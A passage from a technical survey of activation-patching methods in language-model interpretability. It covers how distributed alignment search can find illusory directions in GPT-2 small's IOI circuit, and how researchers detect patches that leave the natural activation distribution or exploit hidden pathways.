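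The learned direction may also beat the gradient direction because other heads read it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that it reaches all the later heads, including the backup name movers, which behave somewhat like name movers. Patching the learned direction also has a larger effect than replacing the whole state at the same site. A direction can be faithful without this larger effect, which needs a separate explanation.

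The result also holds for a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the stream, which reached an FLDD of 190% and an IIA of 89%. Makelov and colleagues then separated the null-space and row-space parts as they had for the MLP, but using only head 9.9's queries. The effect persisted, with an FLDD of 200% and an IIA of 86%.

### Which heads write to the direction

The row-space test concerns only the readers. To find the writers, Makelov and colleagues used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If r is the stream at the last token and o_i is what component i added to it, then for any direction v

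v·r = Σ v·o_i

The residual stream is the sum of the token and position embeddings and the outputs of every head and MLP up to layer 8. Its projection onto the direction therefore splits exactly into one number per component, which can be computed without patching. A component that adds the same amount whichever name comes first can't carry name order along this direction, so the components of interest are those whose number changes with the order.

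Among the attention heads, only the S-inhibition heads had dot products that differed between ABB and BAB prompts. The layer 8 MLP did not write the signal in unpatched runs. Together with the gradient result, this meets both conditions for saying that a model uses a direction, because known heads write the information there in unpatched runs and known heads read it from there.

The solution also appears to be stable. When Makelov and colleagues trained position subspaces on only some of the S-inhibition heads, the subspaces had high cosine similarity with one another.

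They then picked passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, where the projection on the direction was especially high or low, and recorded how ablating the direction changed the name movers' attention and the next token's probability. On the IOI prompts, the direction is active at words that predict a repeated name. The web passages are selected examples, so they illustrate what the direction does but not how often it does it.

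*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reports that, on web text, the heads that write the signal are mostly active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already listed. "Name order" may therefore be too narrow a label for a signal that more generally marks which earlier item to skip.

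### The reply's localisation

Wu and colleagues ran their own search and found the name-order signal in the same place. They trained a separate DAS direction at several points in each layer. In the residual stream at the last token, IIA was 11% after layer 7, 70% after layer 8, 44% after layer 9 and 4% after layer 10. This pattern is consistent with heads in layers 7 and 8 writing the signal and heads in layers 9 and 10 reading it, since changing the signal after the name movers have copied a name is too late to affect the output.

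Within layer 8, IIA was 11% in the incoming stream, 48% in the attention output and 69% in the outgoing stream. It was 0% in the MLP's output, consistent with the 4% for the MLP's hidden activations. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the signal was spread over the earlier tokens. A single direction trained at layer 7 on all 16 tokens before the last one had an IIA of 3%.

To find which heads were involved, they removed one head at a time from the search and measured how much IIA dropped. In layer 8, heads 6 and 10 mattered most, and in layer 7, heads 3 and 9 did. These are the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified with other methods. Among the layer 9 queries, removing head 9 caused the largest drop, which matches its role as the strongest name mover.

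This agreement is useful, but the two results are not fully independent because both groups used GPT-2 small, the same prompt generator and DAS. Wu and colleagues also found that the computation is spread across more heads than a three-head row space suggests. They needed up to 11 of layer 9's 12 heads to recover the copied name as well as all 12 did.

### What a bottleneck rules out

Makelov and colleagues give a general reason to expect fewer artefacts in the residual stream. Every component that acts on a token position adds its output to that position's stream, so the stream is a bottleneck, whereas an MLP can be bypassed through the stream. When a patch makes the layer 8 MLP write a false name-order signal, the true signal from the S-inhibition heads still bypasses the MLP, and the patch adds a second path alongside it. A patch on the stream after layer 8 overwrites the true signal,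 and no copy from an earlier component can bypass the patch at that position.

That rules out one way for a patch to mislead, but a direction in a bottleneck can still be unfaithful. In the three-unit network, the output depends on the input only through the hidden layer, so that layer is a perfect bottleneck. Yet the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 still works there, even though that direction is not faithful.

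The same could happen in the residual stream. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, but many may be nearly irrelevant to a particular task. If one of these varied with name order, DAS could combine it with a dormant direction that the name movers read. The bottleneck argument doesn't rule out such a mixture. The evidence that the learned direction isn't one is the effect that survives in the row space, the direction's similarity to the gradient, and the heads that write to it.

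Patching a single token position can also miss information held at other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a set of patched states a complete cut if every path from the input to the output passes through it, and a partial cut otherwise. All positions of one layer form a complete cut, but a single position usually doesn't, because later attention layers can still use information from the rest of the prompt. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the stream at either word in layer 2 moves the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, since the model still uses the other word from the base run.

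They found that DAS with cross-entropy has a larger effect than patching the whole state at most sites inside the network, including sites where patching the whole state has no significant effect. Most of the excess disappears when they freeze the later attention patterns. These sites are in the residual stream, so choosing the stream over an MLP does not by itself prevent inflated effects. However, an effect that works through attention can be faithful. On IOI, the name-order signal is supposed to work by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing attention would remove a faithful effect too.

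Makelov and colleagues recommend running methods such as DAS at bottlenecks. They also recommend validating the results with evidence beyond their effect on the output, which is the more important recommendation.

### Tracing without a known circuit

The validation on IOI relied on a circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand, and few tasks have such a circuit. Several methods are meant to identify more directly which components write a direction and which read it.

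Merullo and colleagues start from the weights. One matrix, OV, determines what a head writes, and another, QK, determines which tokens it attends to. An existing composition score measures how strongly one head's output feeds another's attention:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The score was mostly noise on whole matrices, so Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 components, each writing along a single direction. Against name mover 9.9, one component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. The other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern.

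Patching these one-dimensional channels gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an IIA of 35%, fairly close to the 111.5% and 45.1% for the gradient direction. This is good evidence of a low-dimensional signal, because nobody optimised the channels to change the output. But Merullo and colleagues already knew from the earlier circuit which heads to compare.

Weights also show only which heads could communicate, so finding out whether a channel is active requires running the model. In a wider search, head 8.3 had the strongest composition with head 9.9, yet removing the relevant component changed 9.9's preference between the names by less than 0.01.

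*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) adds that step. It traces large contributions upstream through singular vectors, using a single pass over 256 IOI prompts. After filtering, 52% of the heads it found were in the known circuit, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refine the approach in a method called ACC++. It works backwards from a head that attends strongly from one token to another:

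1. Split the stream at the attending token into the outputs o_i of all earlier components.
2. Split the head's QK matrix into singular directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. Component i then contributes σ_k(o_i·u_k)(v_k·x) to the attention score through direction k, where x is the stream at the attended token.
3. Rank these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.
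4. Repeat for the heads that wrote the removed contributions. The same procedure also traces writers at the attended token.

The method needs neither patching nor a second prompt. Most of the signals it finds use a single singular direction. In GPT-2 small, the traces separate cleanly into two groups by which name comes first. The signals that head 9.9 receives in one group have negative cosine similarity with those it receives in the other, as expected if a direction changed sign with name order. Head 8.6 is again one of the heads that write these signals.

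Franco and colleagues, however, interpret the difference as two mechanisms. When the indirect object comes second, the model marks it as the second item in a pair, and when it comes first, the model relies on more general structural cues. These descriptions come from a language model and are only suggestive. If they are right, a single signed direction may summarise two somewhat different computations.

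Researchers also can't tell from a trace of one prompt whether a contribution changes with the concept or is the same on every prompt, so they still have to compare traces across prompts. The threshold is a heuristic, and ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

Larger models may have too many readers for a substitute row space to work. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences from examples in the prompt. About 20 heads write the class of each example at its label, and about 90 read it. Knocking out six named writers did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao therefore describe such groups by the direction they write or read, and compare it with random subspaces of the same dimension. The stacked queries of 90 readers would probably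 span the whole residual stream, so the row-space test would again pass every direction.

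## Natural variation along the direction and distance from natural states

When many heads read a direction, the row-space test passes everything, but a researcher can still examine the model's states without knowing which components read them. The researcher can check whether states in unpatched runs vary along the direction when the concept changes, and whether the patch produces a state unlike any the model reaches on ordinary inputs.

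### Measuring variation along the direction

To measure variation along a unit vector v, a researcher runs the model on many ordinary inputs, records the state h at the chosen site, and computes the projection v·h for each input. The variance of these projections is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. If the concept has two values, such as the two name orders in IOI, the researcher also compares the projections of the two groups of prompts. The gap between the groups matters more than the total spread, because the variance along a direction can be large due to something unrelated, such as the topic of the sentence.

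We can expose an illusory direction only by measuring the units separately, not by measuring v as a whole. In the three-unit network, for example, the projection on the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has half the variance of the input and separates any two inputs perfectly.

| Direction | Projection | Variance, as a share of the input's |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | 0.5 |
| first unit | x | 1 |
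| second unit | 0 | 0 |
| third unit | x | 1 |

The first unit alone gives the mixed direction substantial variance. In a real model nobody knows the right parts in advance, so Makelov and colleagues rescale the null-space and row-space parts of v to length 1 and compare how widely the examples spread along each.

This split has the same problem as the row-space test when the network has a single output. Every direction in the three-unit network then has the same row-space part, with a variance of 0.2. The null-space part has a variance of 0.3 for the illusory direction and 0.8 for the third unit, which is the faithful direction. The ratio of null-space to row-space variance therefore makes the faithful direction look more suspicious than the illusory one. Adding a second output that reads only the third unit corrects the comparison, because the variance along the row-space part is then 0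 for the illusory direction and equal to the input's variance for the third unit.

### The two parts of the layer 8 direction

Makelov and colleagues plotted the projections of ABB and BAB prompts onto the null-space and row-space parts of the direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP. The two groups separate far better along the null-space part, which cannot affect the output, than along the row-space part, which produces the patch's effect.

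The researchers give histograms without a separation statistic, but their patching results allow a rough estimate. Those results implied that v_null supplies about 84% of the difference in projection between source and base runs. Adjusted for the lengths of the two parts, the averages of the two groups are about six times as far apart along the null-space part as along the row-space part. The row-space part is therefore dormant only by comparison, since it varies a little with name order. This fits the 13.5% FLDD that remained when the researchers patched it alone.

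In the residual stream after layer 8, ABB and BAB prompts separate strongly along both the learned direction and the gradient direction. The gradient result is more useful because calculating that direction from attention scores does not guarantee that prompts with different name orders will separate along it. So the name movers are sensitive to a direction along which the model's states differ between these prompts.

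### What correlated activations can establish

Wu and colleagues argue that plots of this kind, like any analysis of activations alone, cannot support strong claims about a model's causal structure. They cite Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 tested GPT-4's explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. Some neurons whose activations closely followed a concept had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used the concept.

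Separating the prompts is no evidence that a direction has a causal role. For example, the null-space part of the layer 8 direction separates them strongly but provably has no effect. A lack of separation is more informative because it counts against a direction. If the states barely change along a direction when the name order changes, that direction cannot carry much information about the name order in ordinary runs, whatever happens when a patch pushes the state along it.

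A negative result also depends on scale. Suppose the third unit held x/100 instead of x and its output weight were 100 instead of 1. The network would compute the same function through the same pathway, but the variance along the third unit would be a ten-thousandth of the variance along the first. A researcher who compared raw spreads would wrongly call the third unit dormant. Comparing how much the natural variation contributes downstream is safer. In an MLP, this means multiplying the variation along v_row by the length of W_out v_row.

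Some misleading directions vary naturally, affect the output and still play no part in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct one with four hidden units and the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

The first two units are equal on every input, so their contributions always cancel, and the decision depends on the sign of y. Take a base state of (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and a source state of (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching the second unit alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1, as in the source run. Measurements of spread would not reveal the problem, because the second unit takes both 1 and 3 in ordinary runs, though it is never 3 when the first unit is 1. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in trained models, but the example shows why a researcher should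 also look at the patched state.

### Why patches leave the natural distribution

Wu and colleagues call the set of states that some input can produce the data-induced submanifold. They write that interchange interventions operate on this submanifold by construction. The values that a patch copies do come from states on the submanifold, but the patched state usually lies off it. In the three-unit network, the submanifold is the line of states (x, 0, x), and neither the faithful patch, (1, 0, 5), nor the illusory one, (3, 2, 1), lies on it.

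Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r, and a patch combines the first coordinate of a source state with the second coordinate of a base state. If the source is at the right edge of the disc and the base is at the top edge, the patched state is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

The argument extends to sets of any shape. Suppose that patching a coordinate from one member of a set into another always produces a member of the set. Then the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately, because we can build any such combination by patching in one coordinate at a time without leaving the set. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The argument also applies to DAS, which patches coordinates after a rotation.

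The theorem guarantees that some patches produce states outside the natural set, though these patches may be a minority. If natural states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of randomly chosen patches land outside it. How often this happens in a language model, and how far from the natural states the patches land, has to be measured.

Grant and colleagues measured it with the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). For two sets of equal size, this is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to reproduce the other. They applied it to three kinds of intervention:

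- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. They tested it on 100 contexts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a task where the model has to keep track of which entity goes with which attribute.
- Replacing a state with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction changes it even though nobody intends an edit. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural states.
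- For Boundless DAS, they compared 1,000 patched states with natural ones in the Alpaca experiment from *Interpretability at Scale*.

In all three cases the EMD between natural and altered states was larger than the EMD between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues add that this does not make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong. EMD compares whole populations, so it doesn't identify which individual patches produced unnatural states.

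### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether an unnatural state matters depends on what later layers do with it. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural states harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null-space. This is the set of changes v that don't affect the output of a later computation ψ on a set of states X, meaning that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. It extends the null space of a matrix to nonlinear computations.

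They also describe a harmless case in which the change can be large. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one variable, whose size varies with a second variable. Copying the first variable from another run can then pair values that never occur together, but the output doesn't change as long as the sign stays the same.

A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but affects behaviour after the patch. The dormant direction in an illusory patch is a hidden pathway, because natural states hardly vary along it and any large movement along it is a divergence.

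The classification also depends on the researcher's claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a patch can control the model's answer, but it undermines the claim that the model itself uses the patched direction. Conversely, a change in the null space of a whole layer can still mislead a researcher who is studying individual weights within that layer.

### A silent unit that changes the decision

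Grant and colleagues give an example of a hidden pathway in a network with four inputs and three ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The units compute

- unit 1: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

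| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| either patched state, projected | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

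Both patched states have positive scores, so the patch appears to work. In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is 0 on all four natural states.

To test whether the unnatural part of the patch causes the effect, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural states. The projection switches unit 3 off, and the score falls to 0. They take this to confirm that the effect came from the divergence.

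The example supports a narrower conclusion, because projection also removes the effect in case 2, where the patch works through unit 1, which is active on a natural class A state, and unit 3 stays inactive. Projection therefore doesn't distinguish the hidden pathway from the ordinary one here. The hull is the line segment of states (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), and its score is positive everywhere except at the midpoint, t = 0.5, where both patched states happen to project. At t = 0.6 the score would be 0.05, and the network would again output class A. A researcher who uses this check should first confirm that nearby points of the hull receive the class's usual output.

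In the example, the direct evidence is the record of which units were active. Grant and colleagues recommend auditing such ReLU patterns alongside projection. In case 1, an audit would flag unit 3 without anyone having to decide which natural state is nearest.

Hidden pathways can also go unnoticed when they affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value c and a third class, C. After the patch in case 1, the network outputs A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On the natural states, the network outputs C only when c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only small values of c would see a successful patch and miss the side effect.

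### Training patches to stay natural

One response is to penalise unnatural states while learning the direction. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Grant, compares each patched state with a target h_CL. The target is the average of natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have, according to the researcher's causal model. For a patched state ĥ, the loss is

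L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The total training loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε times L_CL. In the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, small values of ε reduced the EMD and left IIA intact. Because the task uses continuous values, few prompts in the dataset supplied an exact target, so Grant and colleagues had to generate suitable ones.

The three-unit network shows which directions the loss favours. After a patch from 5 into 1, the target is the natural state (5, 0, 5). A patch along v ends up at a squared distance of 32 − (v·Δ)² from it, where Δ = (4, 0, 4). This distance is 24 for the illusory direction and 16 for the third unit, and the cosine term also favours the third unit. The best direction is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which reaches the target exactly and has an IIA of 100%. Its whole effect passes through the third unit, so the patch works by the network's normal route, but half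 of its squared length lies along the first unit, which no later weight reads. In this network, then, minimising the loss doesn't isolate the part of the state that later weights read.

Grant and colleagues' numerical results come from a synthetic task. They generated states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. They then learned directions with either the ordinary DAS loss or a version of L_CL that applies only to the causal dimensions. The EMD along the two features was 0.032 with the ordinary loss and 0.007 with the modified L_CL. IIA on held-out classes was 99.7% and 99.9% respectively, so the patches became more natural without losing accuracy.

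They also tested whether natural patches transfer better. They split eight of the classes into a dense and a sparse group, trained a network and a set of directions on one group, and evaluated the directions on the other. The modified loss again did better. Across 30 training runs, higher EMD in training correlated with lower IIA on the unfamiliar group (slope −0.34, R² = 0.73).

The correlation is clear, but the effect is small. If the EMDs in the transfer test resembled those in the ten-class task, a fall from 0.032 to 0.007 would predict a gain of less than one percentage point in IIA. The 30 runs also used three different losses, so part of the correlation may reflect the choice of loss. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

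### When the misleading patch is closer

Measuring only how far a patched state lies from the nearest natural state, without considering the target, gives the wrong answer in the three-unit network. The illusory patch, (3, 2, 1), is √6, or 2.45, from the nearest natural state, (2, 0, 2). The faithful patch, (1, 0, 5), is √8, or 2.83, from the nearest natural state, (3, 0, 3). Both distances grow in proportion to the difference between the two inputs, so the illusory patch is closer for every pair.

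The two patches move the state off the line in different ways. The faithful patch breaks the usual match between the first and third units, which doesn't affect the output because nothing reads the first unit. The illusory patch moves the second unit to 2, a value it never takes. Setting that unit back to 0 returns the output to 1. The faithful patch uses only values that each unit takes on ordinary inputs, so a check of each unit's range would not flag it.

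Combining distance with effect size isn't enough either. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations. By default, it flags a patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance (distance relative to the natural spread) is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is under 10% of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. This rule labels every successful patch that leaves the natural distribution pernicious, including the faithful patch in the three-unit network. The threshold is also very low for vectors with many dimensions. For a Gaussian in 768 dimensions, a typical natural point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28.

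Grant and colleagues propose a more careful procedure. For a patched state with a given intended class, it has four steps:

1. Find the nearest natural states of that class and fit a flat surface to them with principal component analysis.
2. Project the patched state onto the surface and subtract, which leaves the divergence vector.
3. Add this vector to a range of other natural states and record how much the output changes.
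4. Call the divergence harmless if the largest change is below a tolerance.

This procedure doesn't distinguish the two patches in the three-unit network. If the class is "inputs with output 5", its only natural state is (5, 0, 5). Both patched states also have output 5, so in a linear network their divergence vectors cannot change any output, and the procedure classifies both as harmless. If we use the whole line of natural states instead, the divergence vectors change the output by 3 for the illusory patch and 2 for the faithful one, and the procedure classifies both as harmful unless the tolerance is between 2 and 3.

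### A test with planted pathways

Evidence from real models is hard to get because nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by planting pathways themselves. They took GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B and added units to a later MLP layer, each of which computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·x̃ − b)

Here x̃ is the normalised input to that layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt and the model behaves as before, but a patch that pushes the state far enough along u activates them. Liu and Chen then ran each patch with the units on and off. A patch that succeeds only with the units on works by the wrong mechanism.

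The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between a singular and a plural verb. Each measure's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine success. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

Distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, below chance for every model and type of pathway, and distance to a local flat surface did about as badly. On the verb task, both measures were below chance for GPT-2 and Qwen and close to chance for the Pythia models. Patches that worked by the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did, as in the three-unit network. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push along a planted pathway can change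 the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger push. Grant and colleagues' procedure scored between 0.23 and 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway.

### Moving a patched state back

Better models of the natural distribution can now be used to repair an edited state. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream activations from Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples until they resemble its training data. To repair an edited state, the researchers add noise to it, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

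The learned distribution is close to the distribution of real activations. Fréchet distance measures how much two sets differ in their means and covariances, and it is 0.22 between two samples of real activations. On the smaller Llama model, states that the largest diffusion model generated from pure noise had a distance of 0.53 from real activations. Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions had a distance of 1.99 even though they started from real activations, which agrees with Grant and colleagues' finding that reconstructions fall outside the natural distribution.

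Luo and colleagues tested the repair on steering, where a researcher adds a concept's direction to the state to change what the model writes. Repaired states produced more fluent text at the same strength of the concept. Luo and colleagues did not test the repair on patches between two runs, where success would be harder to interpret. In the three-unit network, moving each patched state to the nearest natural state lowers the illusory patch's output from 5 to 2 and the faithful patch's from 5 to 3. Both patches lose much of their effect, so a weaker effect after repair would not show that the original patch had used a hidden pathway.

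### Checking what the patch activates downstream

Liu and Chen get better results by looking at later layers instead of the patched site. For every later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run and force each neuron to stay within its range. If D is the logit difference between the two answers and D_clamped is the same difference with these limits in place, the hidden-pathway contribution is

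HPC = max(0, sign(D)·(D − D_clamped)) / median |D|

where the median is over natural prompts. A value of 1 means that activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much support for the answer as a typical natural run has in total. Unlike plain distance, the score ignores any unnatural activity that doesn't contribute to the decision.

When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, HPC's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model. These cases suit HPC because it clamps exactly what the pathway changes. Liu and Chen also planted pathways that spread over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. HPC's AUROC for these pathways was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before applying HPC raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia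 models and on Qwen's verb task, but no version worked reliably on Qwen's pronoun task.

They also trained DAS on models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathway was visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches got most of their effect from it. On GPT-2's verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7%. The pathways were designed to be easy to exploit, so these figures show what DAS does when a shortcut exists but don't measure how common shortcuts are.

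Adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later MLPs to the DAS loss nearly solved the problem on GPT-2's pronoun task. The share of successes that relied on a visible pathway fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less useful when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, because DAS could then no longer find the model's own mechanism. Fewer patches succeeded, but over 90% of those that did still depended on the planted pathway.

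Liu and Chen found little sign of hidden pathways in unmodified models. In any model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including those from ordinary DAS, had an HPC above 1. The exception was a version of DAS, run on Qwen, that could not use the largest few components of natural variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. On the verb task, about 30% of its successes had an HPC above 1, all at the last token. Liu and Chen call these candidate hidden pathways, because later layers can compensate for the clamping and distort the score.

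The low rate is good evidence against hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their natural ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it does not cover pathways through attention. For example, the illusory patch in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP changes the answer by shifting where the name mover heads attend.

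## Patching the whole state as a reference

A simpler check than clamping later neurons is to replace the entire state at the patched site and compare the effect with that of patching the learned direction. This check doesn't require a record of how each later neuron behaves in natural runs.

Makelov and colleagues made this comparison in the layer 8 MLP, where patching the direction found by DAS gave an FLDD of 46.7% and patching the whole hidden state gave −8%. The whole-state patch includes the source input's projection on the learned direction, yet it shifts the answer the other way. They took this as further evidence of an illusion, but they did not work out in general when part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked this out and then measured how often it happens.

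### How the effects of separate directions add up

Let z be the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the base run's answer, and let Δ = act_A − act_B, as before. To first order, adding a vector u to the state changes z by w·u, where w is the gradient of z with respect to the state. This is approximate because the layers after the patched site are not linear. Tanyel and Ayvaz make the approximation more accurate by taking the gradient at the midpoint between the base and source states.

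Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is G = w·Δ. A patch along a unit vector d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects sum to w·Δ, because the sum is the dot product of w and Δ written in those coordinates. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions is in the opposite direction.

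The three-unit network is linear, so the rule holds exactly there. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the effects are:

| What the patch replaces | Change in output |
|---|---|
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| third unit | +4 |
| whole hidden layer | +4 |

The first two directions span the plane of the first two units. Their effects cancel, which is why patching the whole plane did nothing.

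If the layers after GPT-2's layer 8 MLP are close to linear, the 3,071 directions orthogonal to the learned one must together contribute about −55 percentage points of FLDD. This opposing effect can arise without a strong mechanism in the MLP that works against the learned direction. In the three-unit network, (1, −1, 0)/√2 has an effect of −4 only because patching it alone pushes the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run, to −2. The effect that this −4 cancels comes from the same kind of artificial displacement.

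### The range of effects at one site

A learned direction has to work for many pairs of inputs, so Tanyel and Ayvaz average over pairs. They define the matrix

M = sym E[wΔᵀ], where sym A = ½(A + Aᵀ)

and E is the average over pairs. The mean effect of patching along d is then dᵀMd. As d runs over all unit vectors, this takes every value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The mean effect of whole-state patching is the trace of M, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For a subspace of k dimensions, the largest possible effect is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. The network and the inputs fix all of these numbers before anyone trains a direction.

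Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a state of two numbers. The input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first coordinate. The eigenvalues of M are 1.207 and −0.207, so patching along one direction has an effect of 1.207. That direction lies halfway between Δ and w, 22.5 degrees from each.

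Patching along the direction adds (0.854, 0.354) to the state. This transfers only 85% of the change that the input makes, and it also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes, by 0.354. Together, these movements change the output by 1.207. The extra 0.207 does not show that the direction isolates the concept better, since the first coordinate alone carries all of the change.

Now suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate, so w = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of ½. This direction is the illusory mix of a disconnected and a dormant direction. In this account, the illusion is the extreme case of a more general inflation, whose size depends on the angle θ between the average change of the state and the gradient.

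If all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to whole-state patching, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Patching along the average change or along the gradient gives the same effect as patching the whole state. Patching along any direction strictly between them gives a larger effect, with the maximum halfway. The ratio of that maximum to the whole-state effect depends on the angle between the average change and the gradient. It is 1 at 0 degrees, 1.207 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

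In the three-unit network, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. Patching the best direction would therefore change the output from 1 to about 9.3, whereas the network outputs 5 on the source input.

### What different training objectives select

An objective that keeps improving as the effect grows selects a direction near the top of this range. DAS with cross-entropy behaves almost this way. Its loss reaches zero only if the patched model assigns the source answer a probability of 1, and the unpatched model usually assigns it less than that even on the source input. The loss therefore keeps falling after the patch has matched the source run.

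A target-aimed objective is lowest when the patch has a chosen effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the squared difference between each pair's patching effect and its total effect T, the change in z when the whole input is replaced. They also distinguish representation-only objectives, which ignore the patch's effect. One example is taking the difference between the average states of two classes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed another alternative, CDAS, in *Faithful Bi-directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*. They argue that maximising the probability of an answer makes an intervention prone to overfitting. CDAS uses the same patch as DAS but trains the direction to make the patched run's next-token predictions match those of the source run. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions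 are, so overshooting the source run increases the loss. But CDAS matches a whole distribution rather than one logit difference, so its effect on z can still be above or below T.

### Results where the reference is exact

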